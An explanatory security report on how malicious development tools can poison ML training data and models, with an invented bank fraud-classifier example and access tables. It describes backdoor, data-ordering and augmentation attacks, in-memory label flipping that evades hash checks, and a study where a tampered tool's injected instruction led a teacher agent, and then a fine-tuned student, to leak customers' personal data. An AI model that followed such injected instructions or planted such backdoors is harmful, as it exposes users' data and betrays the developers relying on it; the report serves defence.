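# Malicious Tools in the Machine Learning Development Environment: How They Can Corrupt Training Data and Models, and How to Defend Against Them

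## The software used to build a model, and why it is exposed

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusts while it works through examples. Building one takes a lot of other software, including package installers, data cleaners, notebooks (documents in which an engineer writes code and runs it piece by piece), the framework that carries out the training, and trackers that log each attempt. All this runs in the *development environment*, which is the machines, accounts, storage and software a team uses to prepare data and to train and test a model before release. Any software that runs there is a *development tool*, whether or not it also ends up in the finished product, and much of it does not.

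The team writes very little of this code. In *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2021) gave the example of Google Translate, whose engineers cut its code from 500,000 lines to 500 when they moved to neural networks. Those 500 lines called on TensorFlow, a training framework of 2.5 million lines. TensorFlow in turn needed NumPy, a library for arithmetic on large tables of numbers. A package that other software needs is a *dependency*, and the installer usually fetches it automatically. When researchers found a flaw in NumPy in 2019 that let an attacker run any code, every framework that relied on NumPy had the flaw too. The flaw was accidental, but a deliberate change could spread the same way.

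### One record on its way into a model

In an invented project, the *example pipeline*, a bank fine-tunes a published language model (trains it further for its own task) to sort customer messages into fraud reports and everything else. The bank has 100,000 messages, each labelled by a member of staff, and uses ten development tools. One message, labelled "fraud", complains of a payment that the customer doesn't recognise.

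A collection script copies the message out of the bank's archive into a dataset file. A cleaning tool then removes duplicates, masks account numbers and writes a new file. To do this, it must be able to change or drop any record, so a difference between the raw and clean files does not by itself prove tampering. Next, a loader reads the clean file, shuffles the records, turns the text into numbers and outputs them in batches of, say, 32, so one pass through the data takes 3,125 batches. The model now learns from a copy of the message in the computer's working memory, and a tool can alter that copy without altering the file on disk, which is called an *in-memory change*.

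The model processes the message and puts the probability of fraud at 0.6. The framework now computes the *loss*, the number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label, here −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.11. Training looks for the *weights* (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how the model behaves, that make the total loss as small as possible. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on hidden behaviour in neural networks, wrote this as

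Θ* = arg min_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where F_Θ is the model with weights Θ, xᵢ is a record, zᵢ is its label and L is the loss.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the framework approaches it in small steps. For each weight, it calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps also change the score that the model converts into its probability of fraud. With the right label, the slope of the loss against that score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the step raises the score. If a tool has switched the label to "other", the slope becomes 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and the framework, still working correctly, pushes the score down more strongly than it would have pushed it up.

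After enough passes, the framework saves the weights to disk, along with the configuration and the files that later software needs to turn text into numbers. The bank tests the saved model on messages it had held back from training, then releases it. The customer's complaint remains in the model only as tiny changes to a very large number of weights.

Between these steps the data sit in files, and comparing hashes is a standard way to detect whether a file has changed. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. *Pinning* means fixing the exact version, and ideally the hash, of every software package to install. To create a *digital signature*, a publisher combines a file's hash with a secret key to produce a value that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key vouched for exactly that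 file. An *attestation* is a signed statement of how, where and from what somebody produced a file. Attestations help to establish *provenance*, the record of where data, code or a model came from and what has happened to it since.

Lohn found in 2021 that machine learning libraries generally didn't check hashes on the data and models they downloaded. Those that did often used MD5, which had been broken for some 15 years, so an attacker could give a good file and a malicious one the same MD5 hash. A secure hashing method prevents this, but it doesn't help if the cleaning tool alters the record before the bank computes its first hash, because that hash will match the altered file. It also doesn't help if a loader alters the record in memory.

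### What OWASP claims, and how much of it is new

Some software components of an AI system run in the development environment instead of in production, the live service that users reach. *Development-time threats* gives data-processing libraries, tools that turn raw data into model inputs, and the training framework as examples. It is a chapter of the AI Exchange, the free guide to AI security that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) maintains. According to the chapter, these components enlarge the *attack surface*, all the points at which an attacker could influence the system, because "malicious development components could gain access to training data or model parameters".

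Other kinds of software are also built with tools that run before release, such as compilers and continuous integration (CI) pipelines, which automatically test, build and often publish software whenever its code changes. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this in the SolarWinds compromise. Their implant waited for the compiler to start and rewrote a source file during the build, so the shipped program differed from the code in the repository. Model building differs in what a tool can reach and what the team can do afterwards.

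Ordinary developers mostly test with made-up data, while sensitive records stay in production. OWASP points out that building a model brings sensitive data into development, because the model has to learn from real data. In the example pipeline, a corrupted package in one engineer's account can read real customers' messages and, if the account allows it, rewrite them. A company that guards its live service closely but treats development machines as a place for experiments gives less protection to the machines that need more.

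The finished model is also unreadable. A reviewer can check a changed source file line by line, though slowly and imperfectly, and some tools flag suspicious edits. There is no equivalent for a model, because its parameters, as OWASP notes, make no sense to the human eye. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue similarly in *AI Integrity* that poisoned training data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. They claim only that this makes such attacks "potentially more difficult" to deal with than attacks on conventional code, and their caution seems right, because conventional code can also hide things well.

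If the bank's engineers discover on Friday that their loader was malicious, uninstalling it does not change the model they trained on Wednesday. With conventional software, they would rebuild from clean source using clean tools, which is often quick. The equivalent for a model is to retrain it on data that they can show the loader never altered.

A little more training is not a dependable way to remove hidden behaviour from a model, because such behaviour can survive retraining for a different task. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of American street signs that misread signs carrying a particular sticker, then retrained it to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network still lost 25% of its accuracy on average when the sticker appeared. The study dates from 2017 and used image networks that are small by present standards, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to the effect in other models.

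### Ways to poison a model, and what the attacker wants from it

OWASP sorts attacks on a model before release by what the attacker tampers with. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes the training examples in storage, on the way to storage or at the supplier, or feeds false entries into a live service whose records later become training data. In direct model poisoning during development, the attacker changes the weights, or the code, configuration or libraries that produce them. This includes *code poisoning*, which means changing the training software to alter the model's behaviour. In supply-chain model poisoning, the team downloads a model that was already poisoned elsewhere.

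The bank could end up with the same fault in three ways. Somebody might relabel 200 messages in the dataset file. A tampered framework might compute the wrong loss for messages that contain a certain phrase. The published model that the bank started from might already have had the fault. Staff who search the dataset file will find the relabelled messages, but in the other two cases the file is clean.

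A malicious tool doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A loader that switches labels in memory changes the examples, which resembles data poisoning, but it leaves the stored data intact, and OWASP's list of routes doesn't include changes made after the data leave storage. Defenders will probably find it more useful to ask where a change leaves evidence than which category it belongs to. An attack's category can also change over time. If the bank publishes its corrupted model, the next team to download it has a case of supply-chain poisoning.

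OWASP also separates attacks by purpose. *Sabotage* makes the model worse on regular inputs. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. OWASP's example is a fraud detector that passes any transaction of one specific amount. According to Gu and colleagues, a backdoor attacker has two aims. The model must reach the accuracy the user demands on the user's own test data, and its output on any input with the trigger must differ from that of an honestly trained model. In their street sign experiments, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

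Because of those conditions, a test set that would expose sabotage can miss a backdoor completely. If no test message contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears. OWASP calls sabotage relatively easy to detect because it affects messages without a trigger, but small effects are harder to detect. Suppose the bank's untampered model classifies 95% of 1,000 test messages correctly. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so sabotage that lowers accuracy by one point would be hard to distinguish from chance.

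Banerjee and Aarne instead define sabotage as loss of capability, and *subversion* as everything that makes a model serve the attacker, including a steady political slant that needs no trigger. Under OWASP's definitions, that slant would count as sabotage because it affects regular inputs. This report uses OWASP's terms.

### Thompson's compiler

Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described how a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, can corrupt the programs it produces. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so each new version was compiled with the old one. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password of his own as well as the correct one. The other recognised the compiler's source and inserted both pieces again. He compiled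 this version once, installed the result as the official compiler and deleted his additions from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with it got another corrupted compiler, with "no trace in source anywhere".

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of an earlier operating system. According to David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson also used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

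He also said he could have picked "any program-handling program". Malka and colleagues have now tested this with `strip`, a utility that deletes surplus information from finished programs and never looks at source code. They placed one corrupted copy among the ready-made programs used to build the Linux distribution NixOS, then built a complete graphical installer from unmodified source. Of the 3,791 programs in the installer that they could start from the command line, 3,790 carried their harmless marker. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip `strip`.

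The same can happen with training tools. A team can inspect its training script and dataset, find both clean, and still get a corrupted model because a program used to build it introduced the fault. The closest machine learning parallel to Thompson's attack also uses a compiler, one that translates a trained model into machine code. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a compiler can insert a backdoor after training, so that the backdoor is in neither the data nor the trained weights.

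The analogy is weaker on self-reproduction. According to Malka and colleagues, a tool can perpetuate itself as `strip` did only if the builders trust it before they build it from source, an old copy modifies the new copy, and the new copy then does the same to the next. A data cleaner processes records, and a training framework produces weights. Neither ordinarily helps build its own next version, so a clean reinstallation removes the malicious code. The damage remains in altered data and in weights that other teams build on.

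In one setting, a corrupted tool can again pass the corruption on to later versions of itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software, that can also rewrite their own code. They gave the agents poisoned practice tasks, and some later versions wrote insecure code on new, similar tasks that contained nothing to prompt it. The contamination often survived further rounds on clean tasks.

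Their experiments also show another difference, in reliability. Thompson's compiler inserted the same instructions every time. Roesner and Kohno found that success depended on things outside the attacker's control, and the attack worked on one of their three agents only after they had changed one of its internal prompts themselves. An attacker who alters training examples likewise cannot be sure that the model will learn the intended behavior. But Roesner and Kohno's attacker controlled only the practice tasks. A malicious training framework can write to the weights directly, and a malicious model compiler acts after training is over; the backdoor that Clifford and colleagues inserted responded to its trigger every time. The protection this uncertainty gives a defender therefore depends on which tool the attacker controls.

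Detection differs as well. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) argues that careful analysis of the machine code could have uncovered Thompson's instructions because they follow fixed logic, whereas behaviour held in a model's weights has no such logic for an analyst to trace. The contrast is real, but it slightly overstates how easy Thompson's instructions would have been to find. According to Wheeler's dissertation, Thompson had also corrupted the disassembler, the program an analyst would have used to read the machine code.

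For conventional software, Wheeler developed a strong defense against a corrupted compiler, in which developers rebuild the compiler with the help of a second, independent one and check that the results agree. Malka and colleagues note that this wouldn't expose their `strip`, which would take part in both builds. Training has a more basic problem, because even untampered runs on different frameworks will rarely produce identical weights, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering.

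## Listing the tools and what each can reach

The harm a malicious tool can do is limited by what it can reach, so the first step in securing a development environment is to list its tools and find out what each can read, change and connect to. Most companies already keep a list of assets to protect, but ISO 27001, the main standard for managing information security, does not explicitly cover development environments. OWASP advises adding training and test data, model parameters and technical documentation to the asset list. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson pass on similar advice for users of Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, and add that a team should find out which third-party software its models and datasets depend on.

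### Building the inventory

It is safer to start from the data than from the project's own list of packages, because that list leaves out anything nobody wrote down. The team first finds every place that holds raw data, prepared data or weights, including backups and copies on laptops. It then lists the accounts that can read or write in each place, and the machines where people or automated jobs use those accounts. Everything that runs on those machines under those accounts goes into the inventory. For each tool, the team records:

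- when it runs and what starts it
- which account it runs under
- whether it can read or write raw data, prepared data and weights, with a separate answer for each
- which passwords, keys and access tokens it can read, and what those open
- whether it can connect to the internet
- whether it can change code that another tool will later run.

Each entry should describe everything the tool's account allows, including access the tool has no reason to use. A quick test is to log in as the account and try to create an empty file in the data folder. Checking one system's settings page can miss some access, because the same file is often reachable through more than one system. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on training environments that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red carried out for clients who had hired them to do so. In one, the attacker replaced a model in Amazon's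 SageMaker platform using credentials with read-only access to SageMaker. The same credentials had full access to S3, the storage service where SageMaker kept the model files. Anyone who checked only the SageMaker permissions would have recorded that account as unable to change a model.

The last item on the list is easy to overlook. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker found a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and used it to edit a project file. Training environments commonly fetch updated code and run it automatically, so the edited file soon ran on the training machine, where the attacker could look for credentials to other systems. The token would have seemed harmless in an inventory that recorded only direct access to data and weights.

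### When a package's code starts to run

A package can run code even if an engineer's own code never calls one of its functions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) covers the package systems of seven programming languages and identifies three ways for a package to run code during installation and four ways to run it later, several of which need no such call.

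A Python package can come as source code or pre-built. When pip, the standard installer, installs a source package, it runs the package author's set-up script, which can contain any instructions. Pre-built packages run nothing during installation, and pip has an option to accept only those. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of malicious packages from past attacks, 56% of the packages acted on installation, 43% when a program used them and 1% when someone ran their tests. Those proportions are six years old and may have shifted, but they show why removing a suspicious package right after installation may be too late.

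An attacker's next opportunity comes when a script imports the package, because Python runs the package's opening file before the script calls anything in it. An attacker can also hide code in a function that nearly every user will call. Ladisa and colleagues give the example of a package with a name close to that of pandas, a popular library for handling tables, with the malicious code in the function that creates a table. This is a convenient place to corrupt training data because the function receives the data that will fill the table.

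A package can run code even if no script imports it. When Python starts, it reads any `.pth` files in the folder where it keeps installed packages and executes lines in them that begin with `import`. The documentation for Python's *site* module states that these lines run at every start-up unless the user switches the mechanism off. A pre-built package that did nothing during installation can therefore use a `.pth` file to run code at the start of every later training run in the same environment. Legitimate tools also use this mechanism. A contributor to the forum discussion of *PEP 829*, a proposal to change it, pointed out that Coverage.py, which measures how much of a program its tests exercise, uses a `.pth` file to start alongside each Python process.

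Python's Steering Council accepted that proposal for Python 3.15 on 24 April 2026, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*. Start-up code will move to separate files ending in `.start`, and Python will phase out `import` lines in `.pth` files over three years. When it accepted *PEP 829*, the Council asked the proposal's author to acknowledge that the threat from an installed package that runs code at start-up is unchanged. However, reviewers will be able to see more easily what a package is set to run. Anyone compiling an inventory should search the package folder for both kinds of file.

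Opening a saved file can also run code. Models are commonly stored in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it. Hawkins and Thompson warn that anyone who can modify a stored model in such a format can run code wherever the team loads it, in training or in production. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the same weakness in Lambda layers, a Keras feature that lets developers put their own functions inside a model. Keras later added a safe mode, but it still loads model files from older versions the old way, so updating the library doesn't fully solve the problem. The inventory should list a downloaded model in one of these formats as a tool with all the access of the account that opens it.

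Finally, plugins are extensions that a larger program loads, and some programs find and load them automatically. Pytest, a widely used testing tool for Python, by default loads every installed package that registers itself as a Pytest plugin, so a package nobody chose as a plugin can run whenever the team tests its code. Ladisa and colleagues found a similar way for code to run in Maven, a build tool for Java, where a plugin runs each time a developer builds the project.

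### Software that inventories miss

Tool lists often miss packages installed from notebooks. An engineer who needs a package can type an install command into a notebook cell. In *Securing the machine learning supply chain*, a post for the security company Chainguard, Newman notes that such commands usually don't fix a version, and that the notebook may exist only on one person's laptop. The resulting environment mixes software from the operating system, the notebook itself and whatever the engineer added by hand. Chainguard sells products for this problem, but a team can easily check its description by listing the packages in each running environment and comparing them with the project's official list.

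That comparison will also show indirect dependencies, which come with the packages the team chose and run with the same access. If each of the bank's ten tools needed 15 other packages, with none in common, the bank's account would run code from 160 packages. Python's list of installed packages leaves out software written in other languages, including much of what runs on the operating system, so the team has to list that separately.

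Security scanners can be missing from the tool list because people think of them as protection. OWASP's advice to add automated security tools to CI pipelines is sound, but a scanner is also third-party software that runs every time the code changes. If it runs in the same job as the step that publishes the finished model, it can often read the publishing credentials too. Its entry should include everything in that job, even though the scanner needs only the code and the list of packages.

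Larger teams often use an *MLOps platform* (short for machine learning operations), a service that keeps datasets, training jobs and finished models in one place. Hawkins and Thompson studied how attackers could use a stolen credential on three of these platforms, Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. Depending on the stolen account's permissions, an attacker could copy datasets and models or poison the training data. A platform needs several entries in the list because its parts expose different things. Hawkins divides a training environment into notebooks, rented computers that do the training, storage for the results, and a registry of models ready for release. In one scenario, a notebook contained the plain-text password for MLflow, an experiment tracker, and that password gave access to the company's model registry. The rented computers often held credentials for other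 systems in environment variables, which are settings that any program running under the same account can normally read.

SageMaker also lets an administrator attach a script that runs whenever a notebook machine starts. Hawkins's team used one to gain full control of the machine, although they needed credentials with administrative access to SageMaker. Start-up scripts rarely look like tools, but they need their own entries in the list because they run third-party or forgotten code with the highest privileges.

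Both IBM studies concern an intruder with stolen credentials, and neither tests a malicious package. Their results still largely apply to malicious packages, because a package that runs under a data scientist's account can read the same notebooks and environment variables as the data scientist. An attacker who uses one may not need to phish for a password.

### Coding agents as tools, and as a source of more tools

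A coding agent's access needs its own entry in the list because the agent usually runs commands under the account of the engineer who started it. The agent also adds software that nobody on the team selected. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each. The prompts described a feature, such as a Python project to do heavy calculations on arrays, and never mentioned a package. The agent running Claude Opus 5.5 declared the expected outside package in 146 of 180 runs, and the one running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 139. These rates are higher than ordinary work would produce because the researchers built the tasks around very popular packages.

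None of the agents' Python runs excluded the latest release, mostly because the agents used an installer that looked it up. But for GitHub Actions, a service that runs CI pipelines, both agents wrote version labels such as "v4" from memory in all 30 runs. Sharma and colleagues counted these labels as out of date because newer versions existed. The larger problem for an inventory is that a publisher can move a label to different code at any time, so the label doesn't identify which code will run inside the pipeline.

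It is less clear how often agents add packages in real projects. Two studies used the same collection of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that agents had submitted to popular public repositories. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency, or 2.8% in Python, and that agents stated a version for 75% of the packages they added. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45% were additions. That is about 24,000 additions, compared with 2,128 in Twist and Zhang's study. Twist and Zhang covered four languages and ignored the files that record indirect dependencies, while Singla and colleagues covered seven package systems. I doubt that this difference in coverage explains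 a more than tenfold gap, and the two studies probably counted additions differently.

In Twist and Zhang's data, additions also come in clusters. In Python, 200 pull requests added 1,237 packages, about six each, partly because a few of them set up entire projects. A team that asks an agent to build a new training pipeline should expect more new packages than one that asks it to fix a bug. Both studies count only packages that ended up in the project's files. If an agent installs a package and then drops it, the pull request contains no sign of it, although the package's code may already have run.

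Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the versions agents selected had publicly known vulnerabilities at the time, compared with 1.64% of those people selected. They caution that agents and people may have been working on different tasks, so the gap may not reflect worse judgement.

Agents may also ask for packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five language models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the public registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of nonexistent packages, and the rate was higher for Python than for JavaScript in every model. All five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker can try to register such a name and wait for someone to install the package. This seems to be uncommon so far, since about 1% of the invented names were registered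 within six months, whether by attackers or by others. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries removed.

Churilov tested single answers, whereas an agent that tries to install a missing package will normally get an error and choose another. Once an attacker has registered the name, that error no longer occurs. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that the attacker's code can then run in the agent's environment, with whatever access the agent has.

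### The example pipeline's first access table

To keep the invented example simple, we assume the bank's engineers run all ten development tools under one account. The account can connect to the internet and write to the folders that hold the training data and the weights. The table compares what each tool needs with what the account allows.

| Tool | When it runs | Training data it needs | Weights it needs | Needs the internet | Can alter data and weights |
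|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package installer | At set-up and updates | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Notebook server | While engineers work | Read | Read | No | Yes |
| Cleaning library | Before training | Read and write | None | No | Yes |
| Labelling tool | While staff label messages | Read and write | None | No | Yes |
| Data loader | During training | Read | None | No | Yes |
| Training framework | During training | Read | Read and write | Once, to fetch the published model | Yes |
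| Experiment tracker | During training | None | Read | No | Yes |
| Vulnerability scanner | When code changes | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | When an engineer starts it | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Model converter | After training | None | Read and write | No | Yes |

All ten tools can alter both the training data and the weights, but only the cleaning library and the labelling tool need to alter the data, and only the training framework and the model converter need to alter the weights. The bank has therefore granted 20 kinds of write access when only four are needed. For example, the account's permissions would allow the vulnerability scanner to relabel 200 fraud reports overnight.

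The package installer can replace any of the other nine tools. A malicious installer that the bank had blocked from opening the data folder could still put altered code into the cleaning library, which has to open that folder.

File permissions also do not prevent changes in memory, which the data loader can make with only read access. The tracker does not need training data, but the bank's training script imports it, so its code runs in the same process as the loader and the framework. From there it can change a batch of messages or the model's weights without writing to either folder. The inventory should therefore record which tools share a process.

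## How data-handling tools can corrupt training data

A record passes through several tools before the model trains on it, and any of them can change what the model learns. Collection, cleaning, labelling and generation tools write their results to files, so a malicious one leaves altered data in storage, where the team can look for it. Loaders, augmentation tools and shuffling code work in memory during training, so a malicious one can corrupt training without changing the stored dataset.

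### Collection, cleaning and labelling

A corrupted collection script can invent records, skip real ones or alter them. The team has no earlier copy to compare with the script's output, so it has to go back to the source to notice. The bank can compare some of its messages with the archive they came from. This may be impossible with data from the web, because the source can change too. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, a dataset that contains the web addresses of images rather than the images themselves. Whoever controls one of those addresses can replace the image after the dataset is published, and teams that download it later will get the new one. If two teams' copies differ, the cause could be a malicious download tool, a malicious website or a routine update to the site.

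A cleaning tool makes so many legitimate changes that a few malicious ones are easy to miss. Deletions are harder to spot than edits because they leave nothing suspicious in the cleaned file. Suppose the bank's cleaning tool drops 200 fraud reports that mention one payment service and logs them as duplicates. The bank expected the file to shrink a little, and every remaining message is genuine. To find the problem, someone would have to check that each deleted message has a copy in the cleaned file, using a script that doesn't rely on the same cleaning library.

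A corrupted labelling tool could show "fraud" on the screen and save "other". The bank would have no earlier version to compare the stored file with, because the label didn't exist until the tool saved it. It could ask staff to label some messages again in a different tool, but a few disagreements would prove little. If staff get 2% of labels wrong, the 100,000 messages already contain about 2,000 honest mistakes, and 200 malicious ones would raise the total by only a tenth. The bank would learn more from which messages have wrong labels than from how many do, because honest mistakes mostly fall on ambiguous messages, whereas the wrong labels that create a backdoor have to cluster on messages containing its trigger.

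### Training data that a model produces

Many teams now use a language model to write or label some of their training examples. A corrupted generation tool gives an attacker more freedom than a corrupted labelling tool because it supplies both the record and the label, and the team has no original of either. The attacker may not need to corrupt the generator itself. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on something the generator only interacts with.

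They studied AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. To train one cheaply, developers have a strong "teacher" model perform many tasks, record every step, and fine-tune a smaller "student" model on the recordings. In the first experiment, the tasks came from τ-Bench, a test set of customer service requests to a simulated online shop. The attacker controlled one of the teacher's tools, which appeared to log actions for compliance. Along with its normal output, the tool returned an instruction to send the customer's personal details to an outside server, and the teacher followed it.

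The researchers set the injection rate at 5%, so 200 of the 4,000 recorded samples contained the malicious action. After fine-tuning, when a 7-billion-parameter student model encountered the same instruction, it leaked the details in all 115 test tasks in each of three trials.

Fine-tuning on the recordings made the student leak the details much more often. When Boisvert and colleagues gave it the instruction before fine-tuning, it leaked them in only 17% of cases. Ordinary *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, therefore does not fully explain the leaks.

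A second experiment used web browsing. The attacker hid instructions in web pages, which put the malicious action into 1,242 of about 54,000 samples (2.3%). One language model labelled each recording with the agent's apparent goal, and another removed recordings that didn't make sense for that goal. Enough malicious recordings remained that the student leaked data in 92% of tests, up from 41% before fine-tuning. This suggests that teams shouldn't count a quality filter as a security check, because the filter checks whether the agent did its task well, and an agent can do that while leaking data.

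In both experiments, the stored recordings contained the attacker's instruction, so a person who opened the right one could have read it. The researchers also tried automated screening with four guardrail models, which flag harmful content, but this was much less effective. On the web data, the best model caught 69% of the malicious samples with no false alarms, but would still have left more than 370 in the dataset. On the shop data, the best caught 21% and wrongly flagged half of the clean samples.

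The student's performance did not reveal the problem either. It completed 44% of the shop tasks, up from 23% before fine-tuning, so the team would probably have been pleased with it. In a related test, the researchers poisoned a student directly, then trained it further on clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. It got better at the tasks but still leaked data more than 99% of the time when triggered, because the reward did not penalise leaks.

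These are strong results, but the students were tested with the exact instruction the teacher had encountered during recording, so the experiments don't show how they would respond to a different wording. The students could also send data to any outside address. A network restriction would have blocked this, but the researchers point out that an attacker could instead train an agent to delete data or change permissions.

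### Loading, and the difference between files and memory

A loader can do harm without writing anything to disk. If the bank's loader switched 200 labels during one pass through the data, it would alter about one record in every 16 batches. Each altered record would stay in memory only until the framework finished with its batch. After the run, the dataset file would still match its hash, and the wrong labels would have a lasting effect only on the model's weights.

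A change to a stored file affects every later run that reads the file, including runs by other teams, but it leaves evidence, because an investigator can compare the file with a backup and work out roughly when it changed. A change made only in memory affects just the runs in which the malicious tool was active, and the stored dataset can still be used for retraining. But the only evidence is the tool's code, which an update may have since replaced, and any record the team kept of the batches that reached the framework. Most teams have little reason to keep such a record until they suspect something.

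Checking the main dataset's hash can miss corruption even when a tool changes stored files. To save time, many loaders store a converted copy of the dataset, with the text already turned into numbers, and read that copy in later runs. A malicious loader can corrupt this copy, which few teams would think to check. A tool with write access can also alter the main dataset before a run and restore it afterwards, so that a later hash matches the original. A hash comparison detects these changes only if it covers the data that the run read.

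Test data are also exposed, because the same loader usually supplies them. A loader that corrupts training examples could leave the test messages unchanged, so that a backdoored model gets its normal score. A loader meant to sabotage the model could omit some of the test messages that the model gets wrong, to hide the damage. The bank can avoid this by testing the saved model on a separate machine with different loading code.

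### Augmentation

*Augmentation* means making altered copies of training examples so that the model learns to ignore unimportant differences. An image tool might rotate or blur a photograph, and a text tool might replace words with synonyms. Because the team expects the output to differ from the stored file, it is less likely to notice a malicious change made by an augmentation tool than one made by a loader.

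In the main experiments on such tools, *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) built three malicious augmentation tools and used them to train image classifiers from clean files. The simplest tool rotated some of the images by 45 degrees and gave them all the same wrong label. The rotation was the trigger, so the trained model assigned any image with that rotation to the attacker's class.

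Another tool used a neural network to generate new images. The researchers had trained this network so that, when given an image of one class, it sometimes produced an image of a different class with a trigger pattern added. The new image kept the original label, which was now wrong. A reviewer would find nothing odd in the tool's code because the malicious behaviour was in the network's weights.

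The most elaborate tool was a version of AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image in random proportions. The malicious version calculated the proportions instead, so that a batch of blended images would push the model's weights in almost the same direction as a batch of images with the trigger. All the labels were correct, and the original AugMix could have produced any of the images.

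The table gives one result for each tool. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Malicious tool | Accuracy on ordinary images, honest training | Accuracy on ordinary images, malicious tool | Trigger works | Where a defender could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with changed labels (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 94.7% | 100% | Labels in the output, code |
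| Image generator (MNIST) | 99.3% | 83.3% | 99.7% | Images in the output, test accuracy |
| AugMix with calculated proportions (CIFAR-10) | 83.8% | 79.1% | 95.8% | Code, running time, test accuracy |

No single inspection would catch all three, so Rance and colleagues advise teams to check both the source code of an augmentation library and its output. The fall in accuracy would alert only a team that knew what accuracy to expect from an untampered tool. A team using the generator on a new dataset might blame the data. The rotation tool is the most worrying of the three because it was the simplest to build and did not reduce accuracy. All the experiments used images, so they don't show how well the methods would work on text.

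### The order of examples

The calculated version of AugMix adapts an earlier attack that changes only the order of the training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that a tool can damage a model this way even when every example is genuine and correctly labelled.

Training depends on order because each batch moves the weights, and the next batch then acts on the moved weights. If θ₁ stands for the weights at the start, η for the size of each step and Lⱼ for the loss on batch j, the weights after N batches are approximately

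θ_{N+1} ≈ θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss, and ∇²L describes how that slope changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second changes with the order because it pairs each batch with the batches that came before it. Random shuffling normally keeps these effects from adding up in a harmful direction. The attacker replaces the random order with one that makes them add up in that direction.

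The attack code can sit in the part of the operating system that handles file requests, in the disk, in the storage service, in the code that picks random samples, or in the component that fetches batches in advance. The basic version has no access to the model being trained. During the first pass, it trains its own small model on the data passing through. From the second pass on, it ranks records by how large the small model's error is on each one and uses the ranking to set their order.

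On CIFAR-10, an honestly trained model reached 90.5% accuracy. When the attacker changed only the order of whole batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. Moving individual records between batches was much more destructive. The best of those models reached 31% in the first pass, before the attack had begun, and accuracy in later passes was close to random guessing. A brief attack could also have lasting effects. One model received data in a bad order only during the tenth of 100 passes, but its accuracy was still three percentage points lower at the end of training.

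The attacks did less damage on text. AG News, a collection of news articles to sort by topic, is the dataset most similar to the bank's messages. Reordering whole batches made almost no difference there, while moving records between batches reduced accuracy from 91% to between 57% and 89%, depending on the ranking. When the researchers drew new random batches for every pass, as is common practice, reordering whole batches reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 points, but this did not prevent the damage from moving records between batches.

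Shumailov and colleagues could also insert a backdoor by choosing batches of genuine images that would move the weights in nearly the same way as images with the trigger. When the trigger was a flag-like pattern spread over the image, it worked 91% of the time in their best setting with access to the model, though this varied widely between target classes. Without access, it worked between 49% and 68% of the time. A trigger of nine white lines worked at most 34% of the time with access and at most 18% without, compared with about 10% by chance.

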